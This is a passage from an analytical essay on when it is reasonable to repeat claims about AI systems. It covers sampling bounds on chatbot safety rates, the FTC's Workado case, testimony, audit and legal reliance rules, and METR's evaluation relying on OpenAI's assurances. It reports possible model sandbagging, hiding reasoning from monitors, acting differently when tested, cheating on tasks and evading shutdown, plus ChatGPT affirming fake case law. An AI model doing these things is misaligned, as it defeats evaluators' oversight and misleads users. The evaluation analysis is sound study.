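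A doctor whom the chatbot's maker quotes as recommending it would therefore have to do more than try it on a few questions. The word "need" ties the standard to the conclusion, so a habit among doctors of endorsing chatbots after ten minutes' use would not make ten minutes enough. The rule covers advertising, so it would not govern an auditor's independent report or a journalist's article. Under the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, everyone who takes part directly in the marketing must check the support for claims, including people who didn't make the product.

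None of this yields a number for how much checking is enough. The best-known attempt at one comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank when the man who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Hand wrote that whether its owner had been careless depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner had a duty to take the precautions if B was less than P times L.

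Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinician can read and judge one conversation for $15, so checking 300 costs $4,500. Suppose also that 20,000 readers will each use the chatbot once because of the publisher's page. If the page gives the rate of dangerous answers as 1% and the true rate is 6%, those readers will get about 1,000 more dangerous answers than they had reason to expect. If one in a hundred of those extra answers leads to an injury costing $10,000, the loss is $100,000. If the publisher thinks there is a 10% chance that the maker's figure is that far off, the expected loss is $10,000. That is more than the $4,500 cost of the check, so the publisher should pay for it.

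The formula works better when applied one step at a time, however. If the true rate were 6%, the first 50 conversations, which cost $750, would turn up at least one dangerous answer about 95% of the time, and one would be reason enough to hold the page and look further. The other 250 conversations cost $3,750 and could prevent at most about $500 of the remaining expected loss. On these numbers, 50 conversations are enough to guard against a 6% rate but, as the next part shows, far too few to support the claim "fewer than 1%". The publisher might reasonably read 50, find nothing wrong, and still have to choose between a weaker claim and a bigger test.

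Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand himself wrote that only the cost of care could ever be estimated numerically, and often not even that. This matters most when the loss would be enormous and nobody knows its probability. Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. A proper evaluation would cost $10 million, and a successful attack would cause a loss of $1 trillion. If the chance that a false claim leads to an attack is one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million and the company need not pay for the evaluation. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion and the company clearly should pay. There is no record of such attacks to show which guess is closer, and the person guessing is often the one who would have to pay.

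The company also has less at stake than the public. A firm worth $50 million can lose only $50 million in court, however many people its mistake kills, so it will check too little if it considers only its own losses. For claims like this one, the formula is most useful for ruling out excuses for not checking. If a plausible range for P includes values at which the check is plainly worth doing, the speaker should either do the check or not make the claim. Some people will then be unable to make reassuring claims about catastrophic risks, which seems right.

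### How many clean conversations

Suppose the publisher's clinician reads 300 conversations and finds nothing dangerous. This result can rule out a high failure rate but not a low one, because a chatbot that fails once in a thousand conversations will usually get through 300 without a failure.

If each conversation independently has a chance p of going wrong, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n conversations without a failure would happen only 5% of the time, so we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

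With 300 clean conversations the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which is just enough to support "fewer than 1%". If the true rate were 1% or more, a run this clean would come up less than one time in twenty. With fifty clean conversations the bound is 6%, so fifty were enough to guard against a rate of 6% but no lower.

Stronger claims take many more conversations to check. To support a claim of fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations, a checker needs about 30,000 conversations without one, which would cost $450,000 at the clinician's rate. But claims this strong matter for a widely used product. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would still give a hundred dangerous answers daily.

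Failures also increase the number of conversations needed. If the clinician finds one dangerous answer, the bound becomes roughly 4.7/n, so she needs about 475 conversations to support "fewer than 1%". If she finds two, the bound is about 6.3/n, and she needs about 630. The invented maker in the table had two bad answers out of 250. It could truthfully say that it saw fewer than 1%, since the observed rate is 0.8%, but the bound is about 2.5%.

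All this relies on three assumptions, any of which can easily be false: the conversations are independent of one another, they resemble the ones the claim covers, and someone can tell a dangerous answer from a safe one.

The 1% bound holds only if the tests are independent. A tester in a hurry might write 30 questions and have a program reword each one ten ways. If the chatbot always handles the ten versions of a question alike, the 300 tests provide only 30 separate observations, and the bound rises to about 10%.

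Unrepresentative test questions are a worse problem, because asking more of them doesn't help. Suppose four-fifths of a chatbot's conversations are in English and almost never go wrong, while the rest are in other languages and go wrong 30% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 6%, but a tester who reads only English conversations will probably find no failures in 300, or even in 3,000. The same problem arises when staff test with tidy one-line questions but patients describe their symptoms badly over several messages. For this reason, the International Network advises evaluators to make tests resemble real use in format and style of interaction.

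The grading may also be wrong. At 30,000 conversations, a developer will almost certainly use another AI model to grade them. If that grader misses half of the dangerous answers, 300 apparently clean conversations support only a claim of "fewer than 2%". The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample, which would show the publisher roughly how many dangerous answers the grader misses.

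A clean run is also evidence only about the system as tested. Developers replace models and change their instructions, often without renaming the product. The same model can behave differently when a different company runs it, because providers sometimes use compressed versions to save money. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider and the settings. A publisher that can't match those details to the product its readers will use can't assume the result applies to that product. A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being tested, and the lack of any mention of testing in its output doesn't rule this out.

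The inference fails for hostile users, because the rule of three assumes conversations drawn at random and an attacker chooses what to type. A prompt that no ordinary patient would type might get dangerous instructions out of the chatbot every time, yet almost never appear in a random sample. Even without such a prompt, an attacker can often succeed by trying repeatedly. If an attacker can make 10,000 independent attempts and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

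So "fewer than 1% of conversations" can be true and well supported without being evidence about misuse. To learn about misuse, someone has to attack the system on purpose. They can then report how hard they tried, which methods they used, and which attacks succeeded. They can't convert these results into a rate for all attackers, since the next one may be cleverer.

### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, LLC made most of these mistakes in one advertisement. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025) concerns the company's tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. Workado advertised that the tool was 98.3% accurate and worked on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It offered an unlimited version for $49 a month, mostly to marketers and other writers.

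According to the FTC, Workado had not built or trained the model in its tool, and had never tested the tool on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They named it RoBERTa-academic-detector and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its figure from their results on academic text.

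The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. Both figures were available to Workado before it printed anything, so the burden of checking, Hand's B, would have been a few minutes spent reading the rest of the students' results. The harm from not checking fell on other people, such as a student whom a teacher wrongly accused of cheating.

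Workado's claim went wrong at the first step. The students' 98.3% was a result for abstracts and ChatGPT, but Workado applied it to marketing copy and four named AI products. Testing more abstracts would not have fixed this. Workado also claimed that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, which the FTC alleged was untrue.

Even the FTC dropped a qualification when it summarised the case. Its press release gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as "just 53 percent". In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, and the best overall accuracy is 74.5%. A journalist who took "53% accurate" from the release would be citing a regulator for the wrong number. The mistake doesn't help Workado much, as both figures are far below 98.3%, but it shows how easily a summary can misstate what a figure measures.

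Workado settled, so no court tested these allegations. The FTC approved the final order in August 2025 by three votes to none. Under the order, Workado may make claims about how well its AI detection products work only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. Workado must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed order also required Workado to post a statement of its evidence on any web page about a covered product within a day of making a claim (FTC, *Workado, LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order*, 2025).

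The evidence has to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". For the medical chatbot, this would mean testing enough conversations to support the percentage, using conversations like those patients have, and testing the version now on sale.

There is little sign that the FTC changed its approach to AI claims in 2026. The rule it applied to Workado dates from 1984, and in September 2025 it ordered companies that offer companion chatbots to explain, among other things, what they had told users and parents about their products. In June 2026, Pao, Brien and Quinn still described AI companies' statements to consumers as being actively scrutinized under existing law. It is harder to say what evidence will satisfy the FTC. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (May 2025), the law firm Crowell judged that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing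 and would probably require information about how a model was trained and tested. A company that buys in a model, as Workado did, may have to get that information from someone else.

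## When relying on someone else's claim is reasonable

Even a publisher that reads an AI system's conversations itself relies on others' claims for part of what it prints. If it hires a clinician to judge fifty of the conversations, it trusts her to recognise a dangerous answer, and both of them trust the system's maker not to have removed the worst conversations before handing over the logs. A duty to check therefore can't cover everything. The publisher has to decide where to stop checking and rely on someone else's claim, and whether that reliance will excuse it if the figure proves false.

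Relying on someone else's claim usually excuses a speaker who had good reason to trust the source, could not easily have checked the claim, saw no sign of a problem with it, and told readers whose claim it was. It doesn't excuse someone whose job was to check the claim.

### Why experts have to trust each other

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) makes the best-known argument that nobody can avoid this kind of trust. Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He concludes that a person can reasonably believe a claim without having the evidence for it if they have good reason to think that someone else has done the necessary inquiry, even if they could not follow that person's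 reasoning.

Experts also rely on claims they haven't checked. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from the early 1980s that had 99 authors. About fifty physicists collected the data, five groups in different places divided up the analysis, and many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. According to Hardwig, physicists repeat each other's experiments only when the experiment is important and "something seems fishy" about it. He thinks we must accept either that people can know such results secondhand or that only the group knows them.

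This argument might reassure the health publisher, but it has conditions. A chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the maker never did the count behind its figure, everyone who repeats the figure has nothing to rely on, however respectable they are.

Hardwig also allows a layman to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is not speaking in good faith. He thinks this matters more to laymen than to fellow experts, because a biased physicist's colleagues can test the argument and discover the bias, while a layman can only accept or reject what the physicist reports. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he argued that scientists depend on each other's character as well as results. They need their colleagues to be honest, competent and careful, and to know the limits of their own knowledge.

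A bigger difference between Hardwig's layman and the publisher is that the publisher could judge the evidence if it had access to it. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and doubted that he could ever understand the case for relativity, however long he studied. But any doctor can tell that an answer about chest pain is dangerous, and the maker knows more about the chatbot mainly because it holds the logs. If the maker would share fifty conversations, the publisher can't claim that the subject is too hard for it to assess. A claim that a model could not help someone build a biological weapon is closer to Hardwig's examples, because few people could judge the evidence even if they saw it. On that question the publisher should defer to experts, preferably ones who don't work for the company.

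### Handing the question back

Being told something is convenient largely because you don't have to defend it alone. If a friend asks how you know the train is cancelled, you can say the station manager told you and refer your friend to him. Philosophers call this passing the epistemic buck. Baker and Clark describe how Sanford Goldberg has used the idea to argue that knowledge from other people's word is a special kind of knowledge, even under reductionism, the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts reductionism with non-reductionism, the view that a hearer can be justified without such reasons. Even non-reductionists generally accept that a good reason for doubt can undermine that justification. The publisher has such a reason, since the maker is trying to sell the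 chatbot.

McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, argues that only the people a speaker addresses may refer a challenge back to the speaker in this way. Someone who overhears the station manager on the phone can still believe him, but is responsible for that belief, because the manager gave them no assurance. So if the maker answers the publisher's letter with a figure of 1%, the publisher can refer challenges to the maker, but a journalist who finds the same figure on a leaked sales slide cannot. It is harder to say whether system cards address their readers in this sense, because companies publish them for everyone and often add that readers should not rely on them for particular uses.

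But even a person who heard a claim directly from the maker can use that only to defend their own belief, and vouching for the claim to others goes further. Suppose a patient reads the unattributed sentence "this chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations." If someone challenges the figure, the patient can refer them to the publisher, who can refer them to the maker, but the patient never knew that the figure came from the maker. If the page had said so, the patient could have decided whether to trust a company's account of its own product.

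Someone paid to check a claim can't justify vouching for it by citing whoever made it. Suppose a hospital hires an auditor to find out whether the maker's 1% figure is right, and the auditor reports that it is. After a patient comes to harm, the hospital asks how the auditor knew, and the auditor answers that the maker said so. The hospital could have asked the maker for free, and it hired the auditor to get an independent answer.

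### Experts who speak at second hand

Most cases fall between the friend at the station and the auditor. Jennifer Lackey argues that experts need more than second-hand knowledge. In her main example, Matilda is a cancer specialist whose patient, Derek, has had scans for abdominal pain. The results arrive on Matilda's day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reads them. Before the appointment, Nancy only has time to tell Matilda that Derek has pancreatic cancer. Matilda tells Derek this flatly, and she is right.

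Matilda has what Lackey calls isolated second-hand knowledge, meaning that it comes entirely from someone else and she knows almost nothing else relevant. Lackey holds that Matilda should not have made the statement even though she knew it was true, because Derek can expect his specialist to explain the diagnosis. In another of Lackey's examples, John Smith, a NASA manager who has neglected his duties, tells a congressional hearing that a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He bases this on a quick word with a co-worker that morning, and Lackey thinks the committee would rightly feel cheated if it learned this was his basis.

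In *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, Benton replies by changing the case. Suppose Nancy, now a fully qualified colleague, is in the room when Matilda gives Derek the news. Matilda knows no more than before, yet few people would object to what she says, because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. Benton concludes that the problem in the original case cannot be what Matilda knows. He suggests that our reaction depends on what Derek wanted. If he wanted a competent specialist's view, a qualified Nancy's diagnosis is enough, but if he wanted Matilda's own opinion, her words mislead him.

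Benton also thinks that Matilda could put things right by admitting that she hasn't yet reviewed the results properly and offering another appointment to go through them. Lackey considered a similar admission and thought Derek would still be entitled to resent the flat diagnosis. Benton answers that any remaining resentment would concern how a doctor ought to treat a patient, not whether Matilda knew enough to give the diagnosis.

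Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, argue that experts pass on second-hand knowledge all the time, and that science could not work if they didn't. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, gave televised briefings on deaths, variants and vaccines throughout the Covid-19 pandemic. He had analysed very little of the data himself, and nobody criticised him for that. Bird and Hills also imagine a blood specialist, Sarah, whose laboratory sends her only the result when a test is straightforward, and the underlying data when it isn't. If she receives only a result showing that a patient is anaemic, she can properly tell him so.

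They attribute Smith's failure to his relationship with the committee. A committee that summons an expert to answer a particular question expects the expert to have worked on it. If Smith's replacement had been in the audience and the chairman had called on him at the last minute, he could have passed on a trusted colleague's conclusion without cheating anyone.

Bird and Hills seem to be right that an expert may assert something she knows only second hand. Lackey's rule would let Matilda tell Derek "Nancy knows you have cancer" but not "you have cancer", even though the first statement implies the second. But Bird and Hills's argument doesn't excuse an AI auditor who has copied the developer's figure, because the auditor is in Smith's position and readers expect an audit to contain the auditor's own work.

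Sarah's arrangement also depends on things that AI evaluators rarely have. Her laboratory has a long record, gains nothing from a healthy result, and sends her the cases that need a second look. An AI developer chooses what an outside evaluator sees and has a reason to withhold unfavorable cases. Some philosophers, including Adam Carter and Emma Gordon, think Matilda's problem is a lack of understanding. Evaluators have a practical need for understanding too, because they cannot tell whether a 1% figure applies to a particular hospital's patients if they cannot explain how it was produced.

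### Underwriters and the red-flag rule

Courts and regulators have had to decide how far several professions may rely on other people's work. US securities law allows the most reliance. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes people who help sell a company's shares or bonds to the public liable for false statements in the registration statement, the document describing the investment. Underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably. For the parts that an expert has certified, such as audited accounts, they need only show that they believed those parts and had no reasonable ground to think them untrue.

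A federal court applied this in *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968), a case about a bowling alley builder that went bankrupt the year after selling bonds with a misleading prospectus. The judge let the underwriters rely on the audited figures for 1960, but not on management's answers about everything else, because the underwriters' lawyers hadn't compared those answers with the company's contracts and records. The auditors also lost. Before the sale, one of their accountants had reviewed what had happened since the audit, and the judge found that he had asked questions, received answers he thought satisfactory and "did nothing to verify them".

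In *WorldCom* (2004), another federal judge considered when banks can no longer rely on audited figures. Banks had sold nearly $12 billion of the telephone company's bonds in 2001, and WorldCom then turned out to have hidden billions in costs. The banks argued that they had relied on accounts audited by Arthur Andersen, but the judge refused to rule in their favour before trial. WorldCom had reported spending a much smaller share of its revenue than its rivals AT&T and Sprint on carrying calls over other companies' lines. She held that a jury could treat this as a red flag, a sign that would lead a careful person to doubt the figures and investigate. She also held that the accountants' letters giving limited comfort about unaudited quarterly figures did not make those figures count as audited.

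The red-flag rule covers figures certified by an independent expert, so it does not permit a publisher to print whatever it has no reason to doubt. A company's own system card is much more like the management answers in *BarChris*. A hospital may rely on a genuine outside audit of a chatbot unless there are red flags, but anyone relying on the maker should investigate first. Under the *WorldCom* ruling, a bank also cannot avoid red flags by reading nothing. The comparison with AT&T and Sprint counted against the banks because a careful underwriter would have made it. For a chatbot, the equivalent red flag might be a maker that reports 1% when competitors using the same underlying model report 5%.

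### Auditors and the developer's word

The rules for auditors themselves are stricter, because others will rely on the audit. Under the *Auditing Standards* of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which apply to auditors of companies listed in the United States, auditors must assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and must not be satisfied with evidence that is "less than persuasive". Auditors collect written statements from management, called representations. Under AS 2805, these are evidence but "not a substitute" for the audit procedures needed to support an opinion. If other evidence contradicts a representation, the auditor must investigate and reconsider whether to trust management's other representations.

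AS 2805 gives management's representations more weight when little other evidence is available. If a company plans to close a line of business, its managers may be the only people who know, so the auditor asks them to put the plan in writing. Someone auditing an AI system could similarly accept a developer's written statement that it intends to keep a safety filter switched on next year. But the auditor should check the records to see whether the filter was on last year.

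Asking more questions is often a poor substitute for checking the evidence. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews recurring failures by auditors. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board had found that some auditors responded to signs of possible fraud only by asking questions. If management is behind the fraud, more questions will mostly produce more false answers.

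Under the PCAOB's *AS 1206*, a lead auditor may rely on another audit firm, and may even disclaim responsibility for that firm's part of the work, if it does so openly. The lead auditor must get written confirmation that the other firm is independent and licensed, and must establish that the firm knows the relevant standards. The published report must name the other firm and state how large a share of the company it audited, for example as a percentage of total assets. The model wording describes the lead auditor's opinion on that share as "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". If the other firm qualified its own opinion, the lead auditor must disclose this unless the qualification is trivial.

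Under AS 1206, a lead auditor who doubts the other firm's work or qualifications must do the necessary work, qualify or withhold the opinion, or withdraw. Firms don't always meet this standard. In *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors*, the SEC described lead auditors who had used substantial work from affiliated firms that were not registered with the PCAOB.

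An AI auditor could divide responsibility in almost the same way. The auditor might report that it tested a model for cyberattack skills, that a named laboratory tested the model for biological risks, and that the conclusion about biology rests solely on the laboratory's report. But the other party has to be independent, so an auditor could not divide responsibility with the developer. Attributing a figure to the developer, as METR did with the test scores it received from OpenAI, shows readers where the figure came from but does not provide a second check on it.

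### Expert witnesses and lawyers

Courts have had to decide when an expert witness may rely on colleagues' work. In *Dura Automotive Systems of Indiana v. CTS Corp.* (2002), a dispute over who had polluted a city's wells, Dura's expert was a groundwater specialist whose opinion depended on computer models that colleagues at his firm had run. He was not an expert in such models, and the appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his evidence. Judge Richard Posner accepted that experts may use assistants, and that a doctor who isn't a radiologist may rely on an X-ray. But he wrote that a scientist may not serve as "the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty", and he saw a problem when assistants exercise professional judgement that the witness can't assess and the other side disputes.

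This distinction is useful when writing up AI tests. An evaluator may let a research assistant collect a chatbot's answers, since anyone can check whether the assistant copied them correctly. But if the evaluator's conclusion depends on whether a grading program recognises dangerous medical advice, someone who can judge that has to be available to defend the conclusion. Matilda's statement was acceptable for much the same reason, because Nancy was in the room.

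Lawyers have the least room to rely on others for the law they cite. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Peter LoDuca signed a brief that his colleague Steven Schwartz had researched with ChatGPT. The brief cited court decisions that did not exist. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, had not read any of the cases. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it said yes.

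The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He particularly criticized them for continuing to defend the decisions after the airline's lawyers and the court had questioned them. LoDuca's trust in an old colleague might have seemed reasonable at first, but those challenges were a very clear warning that it might be misplaced.

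In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to a second firm, whose lawyers worked it into a joint brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The retired judge supervising that part of the dispute discovered the problem when he looked up the brief's authorities because they interested him. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

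Rule 11 does not require lawyers to verify everything. The notes to its 1983 revision list factors such as how much time the lawyer had, whether the lawyer had to depend on a client for the facts, and whether another lawyer had referred the case. A lawyer may therefore accept a client's account of a conversation that nobody else heard. But a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two, so there is hardly ever a good reason not to. The same applies to a journalist quoting a number from a published system card, which is usually a click away.

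### Six questions about a source

The legal rules look different mainly because the people they govern rely on different sources for different purposes. Six questions underlie them all, and the answers show why Sarah, the blood specialist, may rely on her source but the health publisher may not rely on its own.

| Question | Sarah, told by her laboratory that a patient is anaemic | The publisher, told by the maker that the rate is below 1% |
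|---|---|---|
| Is the source competent? | Yes, it runs these tests every day | Probably |
| Does the source gain if people believe it? | No | Yes, it sells the chatbot |
| Was the source in a position to know? | Yes, it analysed the blood | Only if somebody judged a fair sample of conversations |
| Could the person relying on it have checked at a reasonable cost? | Yes, but she would have reached the same result | Yes, a first look at 50 conversations costs about $750 |
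| Were there red flags? | No, and the laboratory sends her the unclear cases | Yes, a note in the system card limits the figure to English |
| Do readers know whose word they are getting? | Patients expect a laboratory to do blood tests | No, the page states the figure as fact |

The answers should not be added up like a score, because one bad answer can outweigh several good ones. If the source could not have known whether its claim was true, its honesty and competence give the publisher nothing to rely on. Ignoring a red flag is nearly as bad. In *WorldCom*, the banks had a signed opinion from a qualified auditor, but the judge still would not excuse them without a trial.

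Self-interest is the hardest factor to weigh. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether outsiders can use it to choose between experts. We might trust one expert over another whose finances seem to compromise them, but we lack the expertise to judge reliably whose interests distort their views more. This is a good reason not to rank two academics by their consulting income, but a much weaker objection to considering self-interest when the only claim comes from the party selling the product. The publisher should then want something besides the maker's word, without having to conclude that the maker is lying.

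How hard a claim is to check matters more when its source has a stake in it. When Standard & Poor's rated a complicated investment using a figure from the bank that had created it, an Australian court held that failing to check the figure was careless. Relying on the figure would be easier to defend if checking it had been impossible, but readers would then need to know that nobody had checked.

Disclosure changes what the publisher is claiming. If it writes "The maker reports a rate below 1%; we have not seen its data", it knows that statement is true, and readers who rely on the figure know they are relying on the maker. Disclosure doesn't make the figure more reliable. If the publisher has seen evidence that the rate is nearer 6%, attributing the 1% to the maker will still mislead patients, who reasonably assume that a health publisher would not repeat a figure it had good reason to doubt.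 The attribution has to appear beside the number, because many readers will never reach a note at the bottom of the page.

### Three sources or one

How much safer it is to rely on a claim that appears in several places depends on whether the sources reached it independently. Benton discusses Matilda, who has Nancy's word that Derek has cancer, and imagines that three more specialists study his scans independently and also diagnose cancer. Matilda would then have much better support than Nancy's word alone, but she would have no more than before if the three had only read Nancy's note.

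Probability makes the difference precise. Suppose the publisher starts out thinking the maker's claim is as likely to be true as false, which is odds of 1 to 1. It then sees a report supporting the claim, of a kind that is four times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is to multiply the odds by four:

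1:1 × 4 = 4:1, which is a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

If there are three such reports and each reporter investigated independently, the publisher multiplies by four each time:

1:1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64:1, which is 64/65, or about 98%.

Now suppose the three reports are a rating, a newspaper article and a buyers' guide, and all took the figure from the same system card. They would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so they add no evidence beyond the card. The card multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, so the publisher should still be 80% confident. If the publisher treats the three reports as independent, it will put the chance that the claim is false at about one in 65, when it is really one in five.

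Reports can also share a mistake without copying each other. Suppose three laboratories test the chatbot with the same automatic grader, and there is a one in ten chance that the grader is so poor that all three will find the chatbot safe whatever the truth. Otherwise, each would publish a reassuring result 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, which is the same four-to-one ratio. All three results will be reassuring about 56% of the time if the claim is true and about 11% of the time if it is false. That makes the claim about 84% likely, compared with 98% if the results were independent. A small chance of a common fault removes most of the benefit of repetition, and adding a fourth laboratory with the same grader would hardly help.

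The four-to-one ratio is generous for a company describing its own product. If the maker would announce a rate below 1% in 95 cases out of 100 when it was true, and in 60 out of 100 when it was false, the announcement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.6 and leaves the publisher's confidence at 61%. Red flags lower the odds. If a publisher is 80% confident and then finds evidence that is four times likelier if the claim is false, such as a run of complaints from doctors, its confidence falls back to 50%.

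Nobody has exact values for these ratios, but the publisher can usually find out whether its sources are independent by asking each one what it examined. A source that read conversations or ran tests can describe them, while one that read only the system card will either admit it or have little to describe. The publisher should count that second source and the card as one.

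## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer

METR's reports record in unusual detail what it examined and what it accepted from the developer, so they show how much even a well-placed outsider takes on trust. METR depends on developers for unreleased models, private records and conversations with the staff who know what happened. It doesn't depend on them for money, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

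### Five things METR took from OpenAI

In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for writing software. METR examined whether this model, or anything OpenAI might build from it in the following six months, could lead to AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, or to "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets the resources it needs to run independently of people and evades shutdown. METR did not assess other risks, such as criminals misusing the model, or whether the model would act against its makers' intentions.

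METR gave the model software tasks whose length it knew mostly from timing human contractors. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate for its predecessor, GPT-5, was slightly lower, at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR then projected OpenAI's past progress forward on pessimistic assumptions, including that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in internal use 60 days earlier, and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most ways of making the projection would give less than 20 hours, and that a system at that level would still fall well short of both dangers.

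The argument could fail if OpenAI knew something that METR did not. For instance, a model might have learned in training to hide its abilities, or OpenAI's staff might have had a tool that made the model much more capable. On its second day of access, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions called the Developer Assurances checklist. Five days later, it had answers to the most critical ones. METR published a summary of the answers beside the five assumptions they supported, and added, "We have not independently verified these statements, and assume they are true".

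The first two columns below condense METR's table, and the third follows from METR's argument. "Sandbagging" means deliberately underperforming on a test.

| METR's assumption | What OpenAI told METR | What falls if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or mislead METR | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and no training directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The 2 hours 42 minutes, which could be far too low, and the forecast built on it |
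| The model is not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its abilities fit the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think its reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR's argument that the model was too unreliable to fool its testers, which rests on experience with earlier models |
| METR's results fit what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | The measurement as an estimate of what the model can do, since it becomes only a minimum |
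| The model has no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | Confidence in evidence that came from inside OpenAI, though METR's own tests would mostly survive |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit are reasonable | Confidential information | The forecast for the next six months, though the result for the current model would stand |

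Some of these failures would matter much more than others. If only the fifth assumption is false, METR is still right about the model it tested. If the first is false, METR has little support for any of its conclusions, because its forecast starts from the measurement.

Even a moderate error in the third would matter. A higher starting point raises METR's forecast at least in proportion, so if OpenAI had withheld a technique that let the model finish tasks 50% longer, the worst case would have risen from 13 hours 25 minutes to just over 20 hours. METR thought both dangers needed more ability than that, so the model would still not have been dangerous, but its safety margin would have been thinner than readers supposed. An error of this size is easy to imagine. When METR dropped seven faulty tasks and counted the model's cheating as success, its estimate nearly doubled, to about 5 hours 15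 minutes, which it still considered far from concerning.

METR tested some of its assumptions. It tried the model with OpenAI's own Codex software, in case METR's setup was holding the model back, and the model seemed to do worse. It also examined 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. An automated monitor that had earlier caught 79% of planted examples did much of the reading. But this check depended partly on the first assurance. If training had taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, clean transcripts would be weak evidence. METR described its own evidence on this point as weak.

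Most of this reliance was reasonable by the test for relying on a source. OpenAI was in a position to know the answers, METR had no way to look them up in the two weeks it had, and readers could see that the answers came from OpenAI. But OpenAI also had an obvious interest in a reassuring result, so it matters how many of its statements the conclusion depends on.

### The chance that all five hold

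Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five assumptions is 95% likely to be true, and that they are independent, so that finding out about one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that all five are true is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77%.

So a reader who is 95% confident in each of the table's five lines should still expect at least one to be false almost a quarter of the time. Nobody has measured that 95%, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99% for each line, the chance that all five are true is about 95%, and at 90% it is only 59%.

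The five assumptions are not really independent, because OpenAI supplied all the answers. If the people who answered were candid and well informed, all five are probably true. If they were evasive, or didn't know what other teams were doing, several may be false together. Each assumption has a 95% chance of being true. If the five are always true or false together, the chance that all hold is also 95%. If no two are ever false at once, their 5% chances of failure add up to 25%, leaving a 75% chance that all hold. The actual chance lies between 75% and 95%, and a shared source moves it towards 95%.

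The five assumptions also share a source, so a reader who learned that OpenAI had kept back a useful tool should doubt the other four as well. A financial auditor likewise has to reconsider management's other statements once the evidence contradicts one of them.

The 77% is the chance that every assumption METR relied on was true, not the chance that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was low-risk. The model could have been harmless even if OpenAI had forgotten to mention something.

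### When the measurement fails too

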